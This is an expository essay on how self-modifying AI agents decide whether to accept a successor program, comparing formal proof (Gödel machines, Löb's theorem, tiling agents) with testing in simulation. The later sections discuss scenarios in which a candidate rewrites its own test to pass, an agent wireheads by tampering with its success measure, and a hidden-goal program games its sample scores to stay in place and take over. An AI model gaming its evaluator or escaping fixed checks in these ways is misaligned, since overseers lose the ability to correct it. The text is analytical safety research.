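# Choosing successor programs by running them in simulation instead of proving facts about them

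## Two ways to decide whether a new program is better

A self-modifying agent is a program that can replace its own code. It may swap one routine for a faster one, rewrite the instructions it gives to a language model, or replace its whole design. Before each replacement, it has to decide whether the new program is better than the old one. A wrong decision can have lasting effects because the new program does all the agent's later work and may also judge the next replacement.

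An agent can try to prove that a new program will do better than its current one, by deducing this from a formal description of both programs and the world. Or it can run both programs in simulated situations and compare how they do. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known version of the proof approach, a hypothetical agent that rewrites itself only once it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. Most people who have since built self-modifying systems have used simulation.

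Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that a coding agent will benefit from a change to its own code, even one as apparently useful as an extra tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup can confuse the agent in another. They therefore try each change and look at the agent's score.

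### Programs, environments and scores

The *current program*, written $P$, is the program the agent now runs. A *candidate*, written $Q$, is a proposed replacement. If the agent accepts $Q$, it becomes the *successor* and runs in place of $P$. The *acceptance rule* is the condition a candidate must meet to be accepted.

The rule for accepting a candidate program is separate from the method that produces it. The same rule works for candidates from random mutation, systematic search or a language model. In *PACE*, a paper on agents that edit their own prompts, ZayxShawn (2026) separates the proposer from the acceptor in the same way, and complains that researchers have spent nearly all their effort on the proposer.

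An *environment* is a situation or world in which a program acts and earns a score. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian formally define it as a set of states, including a starting state, and two functions. One function determines the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and the other determines what the agent perceives of the current state. Running a program in an environment produces a history of states, which a utility function $U$ maps to a number. Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the program need not represent it.

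Write $U(P,e)$ for the score of program $P$ in environment $e$. The agent usually does not know which environment it will meet next, so a comparison also needs an *environment distribution*: the probabilities $p(e)$ with which the agent draws environments for its tests. The expected utility of $P$ is its average score, with each environment weighted by its probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[U(P,e)] = \sum_e p(e)\,U(P,e).$$

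The choice of distribution matters because $Q$ can be better than $P$ under one distribution and worse under another. Researchers have chosen very different distributions. Legg and Veness, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), wanted a general measure of intelligence. They pick random bits until the bits form a complete program, which serves as the world the agent acts in. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple worlds get most of the weight. ZayxShawn had a much narrower purpose. In the main experiments, the agents judged their own changes on the same 40 school arithmetic problems in every round.

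### The two acceptance rules

Under the first rule, the agent accepts $Q$ if it has found a proof that

$$\mathbb{E}[U(Q,e)] > \mathbb{E}[U(P,e)].$$

The second rule uses test runs. A *test run* is one execution of a program in one simulated environment, ending in a score, and the *scorer* is the procedure that turns the run into a number. The agent draws environments $e_1,\dots,e_n$ from the distribution, runs both programs in each, and accepts $Q$ if

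$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[U(Q,e_i)-U(P,e_i)\bigr] > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the agent fixes beforehand.

Both rules concern the same quantity, the difference between the two expected utilities. A proof covers the whole weighted sum, including environments that nobody will ever simulate. In testing, the agent uses an average of only $n$ terms to estimate the full difference.

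Each rule has variants. Schmidhuber's version of the proof rule is broader than the inequality above because it compares the utility of switching now with that of keeping the old program, which would go on searching for other rewrites. Writers on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, often use simpler conditions. The forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* considers agents that accept a successor exactly when Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves a certain statement about it.

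Variants of the test rule differ mainly in how much they require the average score to improve. With $\tau = 0$, the rule is "keep it if the score went up", which ZayxShawn describes as near-universal among self-modifying agents. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, a forum proposal from 2012, also requires that a change improve the average on a set of sample problems without making the program much more complex. The complexity condition guards against candidates that do well only because they fit the particular sample.

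Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, require stronger evidence than a higher average, because a candidate that is no better than the current program will still score higher in some samples by luck. They call accepting such a candidate a *false acceptance*. Their agent switches only when the differences $U(Q,e_i)-U(P,e_i)$ would be improbable if $Q$ were no improvement, and they set the standard so that the chance of even one false acceptance over the agent's whole run stays below a chosen limit.

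They acknowledge that testing in simulation gives a weaker guarantee than the kind of proof Schmidhuber had in mind. Some chance of error remains. The conclusion applies only to the distribution the agent declared before testing, so it may no longer hold if the world changes. The test also compares two fixed programs and doesn't account for how the switch will affect the agent's later search for improvements.

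The test rule runs both programs in the same environments. Suppose a delivery company instead tries its old planning software on a clear day and its new software in a snowstorm. The difference between the two scores will mostly measure the weather. If both programs plan for the same clear day and the same snowstorm, the difficulty of each day affects both scores and largely cancels in the subtraction. For tasks with right and wrong answers, ZayxShawn also limits the comparison to problems that one program gets right and the other gets wrong, and only these count for or against the candidate.

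Many kinds of software use some version of the test rule. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) lists a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass, an automated machine-learning loop that keeps retrying settings on the same validation data, and a pipeline that edits its own code against a benchmark. All three use limited evidence to choose the learner's next version.

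Schmidhuber had used experience in place of proof before he proposed the Gödel machine. His success-story algorithm let an agent modify itself, then checked at intervals and undid the modifications that had not led to a higher rate of reward. Checking afterwards is acceptable when a bad change does little harm before the agent undoes it. Under the test rule above, the agent tries a new program before switching to it, so the trial has to take place somewhere other than the real world.

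### Executing the program and modelling the world

"Simulation" covers two different things here, and they differ greatly in how far one can trust them.

One way is to run the actual code of the candidate program $Q$. This is exact, because a copy of a program does what the original would do if it has the same inputs and random numbers and runs on the same kind of machine. An agent considering $Q$ has all of its code, so it can run $Q$ as often as its computing resources allow, without needing to understand it. Schmidhuber remarks that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs.

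The other is modelling the world around the program, such as the roads, the customers or the weather. The agent has no copy of the world to run, so it uses a model that leaves most things out and gets some of the rest wrong. It can hardly do without one. Schmidhuber points out that if the task is to collect reward over a lifetime, a full test of a single program would take the whole lifetime, leaving no time to use the result.

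In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which the two are easy to tell apart. Their agent is a 27-billion-parameter language model that carries out household tasks, such as finding an alarm clock and taking it to a lamp. Between stretches of work, it reviews its own record, proposes an edit to its weights (the numbers in the network that determine its behaviour), and runs its edited and unchanged selves on the same tasks with the same random seeds. The tests use the actual edited network, which will do the next day's work if the agent keeps the edit. The household is simulated in text, so the alarm clock exists only as a written description.

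The edit that the agent kept had passed a final check on 256 practice tasks that were unavailable to it while it developed the edit. The share of steps wasted on replies that hit the length limit before naming an action fell by 6.3 percentage points. This gain has a fair chance of carrying over to other settings, because whether a reply runs out of room depends largely on the program and little on the household. The benefit of an edit that improved how the agent searches a kitchen would depend much more on whether the text kitchen resembles real ones. Fan and colleagues hope their method will be useful for robots, but they have demonstrated it only in text.

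Even the exact half has conditions. The machine must be the same, or at least equally fast. Russell and Subramanian make the value of a program depend on the computer that runs it, since a slower computer produces the same action later, possibly too late. The program that takes over must also be the one the agent tested. Wu and colleagues discuss a learning system that trains a copy of itself with a lower learning rate (how far each training step moves the network) and gets better accuracy. Comparing the two trained networks on fresh examples can justify installing the new one, but it does not justify using the lower learning rate in all future training. That would require testing the training procedure itself, by repeating the training many times with different random numbers.

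### A parcel-routing planner

An invented example illustrates the choice between the two rules with numbers. The agent plans deliveries for a parcel company. Each environment is one working day, with a list of parcels, a fleet of vans and the state of the roads. A program receives this information and returns routes, and the scorer gives higher scores for on-time parcels and lower scores for delays.

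The current program $P$ scores 0.80 in every environment. The candidate $Q$ normally returns the same routes as $P$, but sooner, and scores 0.82. In 1 environment in 100,000, however, $Q$ fails and causes so much damage that it scores −10,000.

| | Score in ordinary environments | Score in 1 environment in 100,000 | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $Q$ | 0.82 | −10,000 | about 0.72 |

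Identical routes can get different scores because the score also depends on how long the planner takes. Russell and Subramanian work through a similar case, in which a machine reads the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine has to finish before the next letter arrives, which happens at an unpredictable time. They also treat tasks in which each second of computation reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount $c$, so a procedure whose decisions are worth $q$ and which takes $t$ seconds has a value of $q - ct$. If $c$ is 0.01 for the parcel planner, then $Q$'s advantage of 0.02 corresponds to answering two seconds earlier.

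The agent should reject $Q$ because the rare failures lower its average by about 0.10, five times as much as the quicker answers raise it. Yet $Q$ looks like an unusually safe proposal because it speeds up the program without changing the routes. Schmidhuber himself uses a routine that runs twice as fast as an example of a change whose benefit may be easy to prove.

The example also assumes that the simulated roads match the real ones, the environment distribution is correct, and the scorer measures what the company cares about. If the agent reaches the wrong answer, it is only because the failure is rare.

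If the agent draws a hundred environments at random, it will almost certainly see $Q$ win by 0.02 in every one, and a rule based only on the average will accept $Q$. If the agent requires a proof that $Q$ is better, it will keep $P$, because $Q$ is worse and correct reasoning from true premises cannot prove otherwise. But it would also keep $P$ if $Q$ had no fault and the proof were too hard to find, so it cannot conclude from a failed search that $Q$ has a fault. The agent has the code of both programs, so it could try to work out on which days $Q$ might behave differently from $P$ and run its tests on those days.

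## What a proof about a successor requires

To prove anything about how the faster parcel planner compares with the old one, the agent needs the code of both programs and formal statements of how its computer works, how the roads and customers behave, and what counts as a good result. Schmidhuber worked out in detail the design of an agent that has all of this and rewrites itself only when it has a proof that justifies the change.

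### The Gödel machine, step by step

The machine's initial program $P$ has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. The machine can replace either part.

At any time $t$, its goal is to maximise the reward it expects over the rest of its life:

$$u(s,Env)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Bigl[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,Env\Bigr].$$

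Here $s$ is the content of the machine's memory, $Env$ is the state of the world, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. The probability distribution $\mu$ describes how the world responds to the machine. The machine may have access only to a set $M$ of distributions that includes $\mu$.

Everything the machine proves rests on axioms that its designer writes into $P$. Hardware axioms describe how the memory changes from one cycle to the next. For example, the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps. Reward axioms set the reward for events and the penalty for computation. For example, the total reward might rise by 3 whenever a certain input reads "11". Environment axioms limit how the world can respond to the machine's outputs. The remaining axioms cover arithmetic, probability theory, the utility function and the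 initial content of the memory, which includes $P$. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own code.

The proof searcher runs many short programs that write proofs. These programs can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording what some part of the memory currently holds, so no proof can contain an invalid step. Because of the recording instruction, even this machine, the standard example of an agent that relies on proof, gets some of its premises by running a routine and recording the output.

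The searcher divides its time according to a probability $\Pr(w)$ that it assigns to each proof-writing program $w$, giving shorter programs higher probabilities. In phase $i$ it runs every $w$ with $\Pr(w)\ge 2^{-i}$ for $2^i\Pr(w)$ steps. A program with probability 1/8 therefore gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and four in phase 5. If $w$ needs $f$ steps to write its proof, the whole search takes a small multiple of $f/\Pr(w)$ steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal because $1/\Pr(w)$ doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task, but it can still be enormous. A program of 20 instructions from a set of 10 has probability $10^{-20}$, so at a billion steps a second the search would take about 3,000 years for each step of $w$. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite the searcher too, once it finds a proof that this is worth doing.

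The searcher looks for pairs: a program called *switchprog*, which would write new code over $P$, and a proof of the *target theorem* about it. The target theorem compares two versions of the machine's near future that differ in one bit of memory, the *switchbit*:

$$u[s(t_1)\text{ with switchbit}=1,\;Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1)\text{ with switchbit}=0,\;Env(t_1)].$$

The machine runs *switchprog* if the bit is 1 at time $t_1$ and keeps running $P$ if it is 0. The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking takes time. Once the searcher has a proof, a fixed routine confirms that the last line has the right form and that $t_1$ has not passed. It then sets the bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ is over, and hands control to *switchprog*.

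Schmidhuber gives a short proof that a rewrite accepted in this way is "globally optimal". Continuing with $P$ includes continuing the search, so the right-hand side already counts every better rewrite that $P$ might find later. Suppose that switching now is worth 5, but that $P$ would probably find a rewrite tomorrow worth 8, even after subtracting what is lost by waiting. The target theorem is then false, and the machine waits. The utility also covers the rest of the machine's life, including all the rewrites the successor will make, so a proof that this rewrite is good already accounts for them.

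The result shows only that switching now beats waiting for this particular searcher, given these axioms, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. Some other program could still be far better than the successor.

### Unprovable improvements and assumed priors

The main limit, which Schmidhuber states himself, is that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements that it cannot prove to be improvements. This is because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unproved. A machine with limited time and memory must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long for it to find.

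Rice's theorem says that no general procedure can decide any nontrivial question about what programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events while it runs. A proof also needs to establish only which of two utilities is higher, without computing either. He adds that where no proof exists, humans can't do much either. This is less convincing, because engineers often install improvements that they have tested but can't prove.

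A separate problem is that a proof about the outside world depends on the assumptions about the world in its axioms. In the parcel example, $Q$ gains 0.02 on an ordinary day and loses about 10,000 on a day when it fails, so it is better than $P$ only if failures are rarer than about 1 in 500,000. Suppose the designer guesses that the rate is 1 in a million and includes that figure in the axioms. The machine can then prove that $Q$ has a mean score of 0.81 against 0.80 for $P$, and it will switch to $Q$. But if the true rate is ten times higher, $Q$ is the worse program, even though every step of the proof is valid.

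The designer can assume less by giving the machine a larger set $M$ of possible distributions. Schmidhuber even allows $M$ to contain every distribution that a computer could calculate. But the larger the set, the harder it is to prove that $Q$ is better whichever distribution is correct. A proof also removes doubt only about what follows from the assumptions, not about the assumptions themselves. The agent that tests has a similar problem, since it also has to choose an environment distribution.

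### The Vingean principle

Even with perfect axioms, an agent usually can't approve a smarter successor by working out everything the successor will do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explain why in a paper whose abstract appears in *New report*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about those actions in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *Vingean principle*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

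Arbital's encyclopedia article *Vingean reflection* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as its example. The programmers did not know which moves it would play against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they could conclude that it would try to win and would do so competently. In formal work, the same principle requires statements about the successor's actions to have the form "whatever action it takes, ...", without naming the action.

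Test runs remove the need for prediction only in the environments that the agent simulates. The agent needs a proof to cover the others, and the natural way to write one is to argue that the successor will act only on good reasons. This argument causes problems when those reasons are themselves proofs.

### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Take a formal system $T$ that includes arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem states:

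$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi),\text{ then } T\text{ proves }\varphi.$$

The formula $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ means "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". $T$ can prove this formula only when it also proves $\varphi$, even though anyone who trusts $T$ believes the formula for every $\varphi$.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$. If we add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as an axiom, the enlarged system proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. Adding "not $\varphi$" to $T$ causes a contradiction exactly when $T$ proves $\varphi$, so the enlarged system also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that $T$ proves $\varphi$.

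Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show how this affects an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A component that the agent doesn't fully trust suggests another action, with a proof in $T$ that the suggestion has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default.

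Anyone who believes the theorems of $T$ can see that this agent does at least as well as its default. Now let the agent consider a successor with the same design and the same $T$. Let $\varphi(a)$ be the statement that action $a$ is at least as good as the successor's default. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will either take the default or take an action $a$ for which $T$ proves $\varphi(a)$. To conclude that the successor will do at least as well as its default, the agent needs one more step:

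$$\Box\varphi(a)\rightarrow\varphi(a)\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only if it proves $\varphi(a)$ for every action, which would require the default to be the worst action available. So in any ordinary case the agent can't finish the argument. This problem, called the *Löbian obstacle*, arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent.

Adding the missing step to $T$ as an axiom makes $T$ inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares describe a bad decision that follows from this kind of trust. An agent wants a button to be pressed eventually, and it doesn't matter when. It can press the button now or wait until the next moment, when it will face the same choice. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will eventually be pressed. Either way the button gets pressed, so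 it waits. Its later self reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. They call this the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't prove that waiting is safe, so it falls back on its default and presses the button.

A solution therefore has to allow some trust in later proofs, but less than this. One approach uses a ladder of systems $T_0, T_1, T_2,\dots$, each with an extra axiom that the proofs of the system below are sound. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$. But after seven rewrites it reaches $T_0$ and can't justify another this way.

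Fallenstein and Soares prefer an infinite sequence in which each system trusts the *next* one, so that the agent never runs out of systems. This trust covers only statements that a computer could check one time step at a time, such as "up to time $\ell$, the AI does not destroy the world". They show that comparisons of expected reward can take this form if the environment is computable and later rewards count for less.

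### The chocolate example

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, the forum post about agents that accept successors based on proofs in Peano arithmetic, uses a toy version of the problem. Someone asks program $X$ either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program $Y$, whose source code it can read, as its successor. $X$ is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. To keep the example simple, $X$ can find out instantly whether Peano arithmetic proves a given statement, which no real computer can do.

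A program that takes chocolate and refuses all successors is a winner, but it can never improve. A program that accepts only exact copies of itself can't improve either. If $X$ accepts $Y$ whenever arithmetic proves $Y$ is a winner, $X$ is more flexible, but it refuses a copy of itself because of the Löbian obstacle.

One repair is for $X$ to accept $Y$ whenever arithmetic proves the statement $\varphi$, "if $X$ is a winner, then $Y$ is a winner", but then $X$ accepts every program as well as itself. If arithmetic proves $\varphi$, then $X$ accepts $Y$. By definition, a winner accepts only winners, so if $X$ accepts $Y$, then $\varphi$ is true. This argument can be carried out in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$, and by Löb's theorem it proves $\varphi$. $X$ therefore accepts $Y$ whatever $Y$ does, even if $Y$ refuses chocolate.

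The rule that works is based on how many steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. $X$ says yes to chocolate, and it accepts $Y$ if arithmetic proves that for every $n$, if $X$ can't lose within $n$ steps, then neither can $Y$.

We can show by induction that $X$ is a winner. $X$ takes the chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. Any $Y$ that it accepts comes with a proof that $Y$ can't lose in one step either, and the theorems of arithmetic are true, so $X$ can't lose within two steps. The same proof now shows that $Y$ can't lose within two steps, so $X$ can't lose within three, and so on for any number of steps.

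$X$ also accepts itself, because "if $X$ can't lose within $n$ steps, then $X$ can't lose within $n$ steps" is trivially provable. The trick that got every program accepted no longer works, because if $X$ can't lose within $n+1$ steps and accepts $Y$, it follows only that $Y$ can't lose within $n$ steps, which is always one step short of what $X$ requires.

A step has to mean a handover to a successor. One reader of the post took it to mean a step of computation and at once found a counterexample: a program that runs $X$ to the end and then refuses the chocolate, so it loses after running longer than $X$.

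Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, credits the example to the forum user cousin_it and changes the definition of a good program. A good program now says yes to chocolate and accepts a successor only when a *proof* exists that the successor is also good by this definition. Payor's program accepts $Y$ when it finds a proof that $Y$ is good. To approve itself, it must show that whenever it accepts $Y$, there is a proof that $Y$ is good. This follows from how it accepts programs, so the program can approve itself.

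Payor's method makes a real but narrow gain. His program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that the next program can be proved good, although such a successor seems just as safe. He describes the method as brittle and closely fitted to this problem. In both versions, the guarantee that the whole chain takes chocolate also depends on someone outside the system trusting the proofs.

### What program analysis can prove

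Engineers routinely prove useful facts about real programs, although no procedure can decide such facts for every program. They do this by writing programs that are easy to analyse, and a self-modifying agent could do the same. For example, to replace the routine that chooses its actions, the agent could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every move between groups that the new routine might cause, including some that can't really happen. The result is a finite diagram, which a computer can check completely. If the check succeeds, the agent accepts the routine, and if it fails, the agent looks for another that is easier to check. Some good candidates will fail, but that may be a minor loss.

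The reply is that the Löbian obstacle arises when the successor will itself choose successors, using methods that the present agent can't follow, and has nothing to do with undecidability. Research on the obstacle began by requiring a proof with every change, and nobody working on it expects to decide every case. Ordinary verification can show that a loop ends because a counter falls to zero, but it has no similar way to check the design of the millionth program in a chain, which nobody has written yet. The agent can only argue that each program in the chain approves nothing unsafe, because its predecessor approved only programs that meet this condition. This argument requires the agent to trust its successor's proofs.

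The objection is strong for a single change with a known specification, and much weaker for an open-ended chain of changes. In an intermediate case, the successors change but the checker stays outside their control. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working example, an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) whose rules users can alter while it runs. A person, a language model or a search program can propose an alteration, but must supply a proof that everything that worked before will still give the same result. A small trusted checker examines the proof. The checker accepted a rule that treats a number as an instruction to multiply, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24 while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. It rejected an alteration that would have doubled every numerical result.

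The same requirement would have ruled out the faulty parcel planner, because $P$ produces usable routes on the days when $Q$ fails. It would also have ruled out a planner with better routes, since those routes would differ from $P$'s. A proof that a change breaks nothing is often feasible, but it doesn't show that the change is an improvement.

Researchers who study the obstacle don't claim that real agents will work entirely by proof, and the abstract in MIRI's announcement calls this unlikely. Yudkowsky considers statistical testing unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, but in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) he admits that formal logic describes most of the world poorly. He compares the work to explaining how a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess. The explanation isn't enough to build Deep Blue, but someone who can't give it has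 probably misunderstood the game. He says he can't be certain the comparison holds.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

Yudkowsky's post announced a paper he wrote with Marcello Herreshoff. The paper introduced the term *tiling agents* for agents that approve successors very like themselves, as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor. It left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities could approve such successors. Löb's theorem concerns proofs and doesn't carry over directly to probabilities, but switching to probabilities doesn't by itself remove the difficulty. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an earlier system by Paul Christiano and others, which uses probabilities in place of proofs, runs into almost the same procrastination paradox.

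*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self when it had the chance. The agents use *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

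Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. It assumes that utility depends only on what the agent does, not on how it came to do it. Suppose a robot could either solder in a circuit that forces it to turn left tomorrow, or pretend to solder and then turn left anyway. Both plans look the same from outside and have the same utility, so the robot never has a reason to prefer the modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in advance with one calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust and the Vingean principle plays no part.

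In a more realistic version, the agent chooses each action when the time comes, knowing only that its later choices will follow the same rule. Such an agent can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and gets \$10 for green both times, \$5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, even though it would do better to rewrite itself to press green both times. The theorem therefore has to assume that such failures don't occur. It also assumes that each modification fixes the response to just one other observation and can't trigger further modifications.

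Under these assumptions, the agent gains nothing by forcing a particular later action. Forcing one is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and any action later, and the agent expects its own later choice to do at least as well as the later action in that combination.

The argument depends mostly on the expectation about the later choice, which Demski and colleagues admit is a strong assumption. The agent doesn't need to know which action it will choose, but it must not underestimate how good the choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows an error of size $\varepsilon$ in this estimate. The agent might then prefer a modification, but by no more than $\varepsilon$. The agent would still have to reduce the error by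 learning.

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches. The results describe when an agent has no reason to change how it makes decisions. The parcel planner faces a different question, because an agent that already has a candidate $Q$, with a faster routine or a different design, still needs some way to find out whether $Q$ is better than $P$.

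## Proposed agents that choose successors by testing

Designers of self-modifying agents have proposed several ways to judge changes without proof. Some agents try a candidate on sample problems before switching to it, while others install it and then track their reward. Nearly all of these agents have parts they cannot modify, because a candidate that could rewrite its own test could pass without being any better.

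### An optimizer that rewrites itself

In February 2012, jacobt, a user of the forum LessWrong, posted *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, which describes an *optimizer*, a program that searches for good answers to problems whose answers are easy to check. Each problem comes with a small program that scores answers between 0 and 1. In one example, the task is to pick some of the numbers 4, 5, −3, −5, −6 and 9 that add up to zero. Picking 4, 5, −3 and −6 scores 1, and a wrong choice scores 0. Each step of computation also reduces the optimizer's score slightly. Here $s(Q,x)$ is the score of candidate $Q$ on problem $x$ after this deduction.

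To score $Q$, the agent runs it on $N$ sample problems and subtracts a penalty for the length of its code:

$$S(Q)=\frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{N}s(Q,x_i)-k\,\ell(Q)\Bigr].$$

Here $\ell(Q)$ is the length of the code after compression, and a negative result counts as zero. jacobt points out that without the penalty, the best candidate would store the best answers people have already found to the sample problems. The penalty discourages this because a list of stored answers gets longer with every problem, unlike a general method.

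The number $k$ is hard to choose. If it is too low, the program keeps stored answers, and if it is too high, the program stays simple and stupid. The sample code sets $k$ to 0.1, so ten extra units of length cancel the score from one fully solved problem. A program with a compressed length of 10,000 therefore scores zero unless there are more than 1,000 sample problems. jacobt isn't sure a good balance exists, and suggests looking for one in pilot trials with held-out tests.

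The penalty could also do harm. Suppose the parcel planner contains code that matters on only 1 day in 100,000. Deleting this code shortens the program and almost certainly changes none of its scores on a sample of 100 days, so the agent would count the deletion as an improvement.

A loop gives the current optimizer the problem of writing an optimizer with a high score $S$, at first with a limit of a million steps. If the new program scores higher than the current one, it takes over and the limit returns to a million. Otherwise the limit doubles and the current program tries again. People can also submit candidates, under the same acceptance rule. The sample problems, the scorer and the loop never change.

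jacobt argues that this arrangement is safe because the selection is greedy: the loop takes whatever scores higher now and never looks further ahead. A program that gave up part of its score to gain resources for later would lose to one that just solved the problems. In a thought experiment, a person locked in a room earns a reward for each solved problem, and one of the problems is to design a successor. The person will die before the successor starts work, so there is nothing to gain from building a hidden purpose into it.

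Several commenters doubted that greedy selection would keep programs from making long-term plans. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced humans, who make such plans and care about things that never helped their ancestors reproduce. The length penalty might favour a program with goals of its own, since a general ability to model the world and pursue goals could take less code than a long list of special methods. jacobt accepted that goals could drift in this way, but thought "just solve the problems" was a simple goal that would also score well.

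Another commenter asked what would happen if the first optimizer were a crude simulation of a human brain that knew about the loop and wanted to take over the world. Such a program could solve the sample problems well to stay in place. jacobt answered that nobody should start with a program that has drives about the outside world. But then the system's safety depends partly on the first program, because greedy selection only removes plans that lower a program's score on the sample problems.

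Some commenters thought the loop wouldn't get far because every successor has to beat the program before it, so the agent can't go through a worse program to reach a better one. jacobt replied that brute-force search would eventually find any program with a higher score, which leaves open how long the search would take. Another objection was that the plan amounts to running a billion AIs and hoping that none of the evil ones gets out of hand during testing. The post's answer to such dangers is to keep the machine physically disconnected until it has produced its result.

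### Testing the forecaster

Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, proposed an agent that forecasts what a candidate would bring about if it ran. He later named the design GOLEM, for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. One component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a candidate $Q$ would lead to each possible future world $W$. Another, the Goal Evaluator, gives each world a value $G(W)$ according to how well it fulfils the agent's goal. The agent runs the program with the highest expected value:

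$$\sum_W \Pr(W\mid Q)\,G(W).$$

A bad Predictor would make these values useless, so the agent tests the Predictor by *backtesting*, which means checking how well a Predictor would have forecast events already on record. The agent keeps a history of its actions, internal states and observations. In the parcel company, a component called the Tester could give a Predictor the records up to the end of March, along with the program that ran in April. It would then compare the Predictor's forecast for April with the actual deliveries.

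With a good Predictor, the agent could reject a harmful candidate without letting it act. But the history covers only programs the agent has already run. Two Predictors can make the same forecasts for all of these programs and different forecasts for a new design, and a backtest can't show which is right. The forecasts are therefore most trustworthy for candidates that closely resemble old programs, but an agent that is improving quickly will often have to judge less similar ones.

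The agent can replace its current program, its Predictor, and the Searcher, which looks for new candidates. In the 2010 version, it can't change the Tester, the Goal Evaluator, or the Metaprogram that directs the search and chooses the winners. The Goal Evaluator sits outside the agent. The post's title comes from a joke by a friend of Goertzel's, who said that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to keep reminding it of its original goals.

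Goertzel calls an agent *steadfast* if it keeps the same goals over a long time. He conjectures that his proposed agent is steadfast if its goal includes preserving the fixed parts, the Goal Evaluator works correctly, and nobody tampers with the hardware. He had completed only part of a proof when he published the post. In *GOLEM* (2014), he still offered only what he called an "informal but careful argument". Even a complete proof would show only that the agent keeps its goal. The agent would still depend on the Predictor when judging whether a particular candidate serves that goal better than the current program.

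A reader of the 2010 post said the first thing to prove was that the agent wouldn't *wirehead*, meaning tamper with its own measure of success instead of pursuing the goal. Goertzel replied that the agent could wirehead only by changing its fixed parts, so a proof that they stay the same would be enough. That is a fair answer if the Goal Evaluator is sound, but he considers building a sound one the hardest part of the problem. The evaluator has to keep to the spirit of the original goals as the world changes. If it is itself a learning system of the same design, it needs its own evaluator. This chain of evaluators has to end somewhere, perhaps with a human or hard-wired code.

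Goertzel has since become more willing to let the fixed parts change. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) compares a fixed GOLEM with an adaptive one, in which experience can alter everything, including the Tester and the Goal Evaluator. He expects the fixed version to be easier to prove safe and the adaptive version to learn better. He also finds it peculiar to bind an advanced system forever to requirements set by a much less advanced one. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) suggests a compromise in which the top-level goals change much more slowly than the rest of the system. But if the goals can change at all, a successor could score very well on the current goals and badly on the original ones.

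### Undoing changes that don't pay

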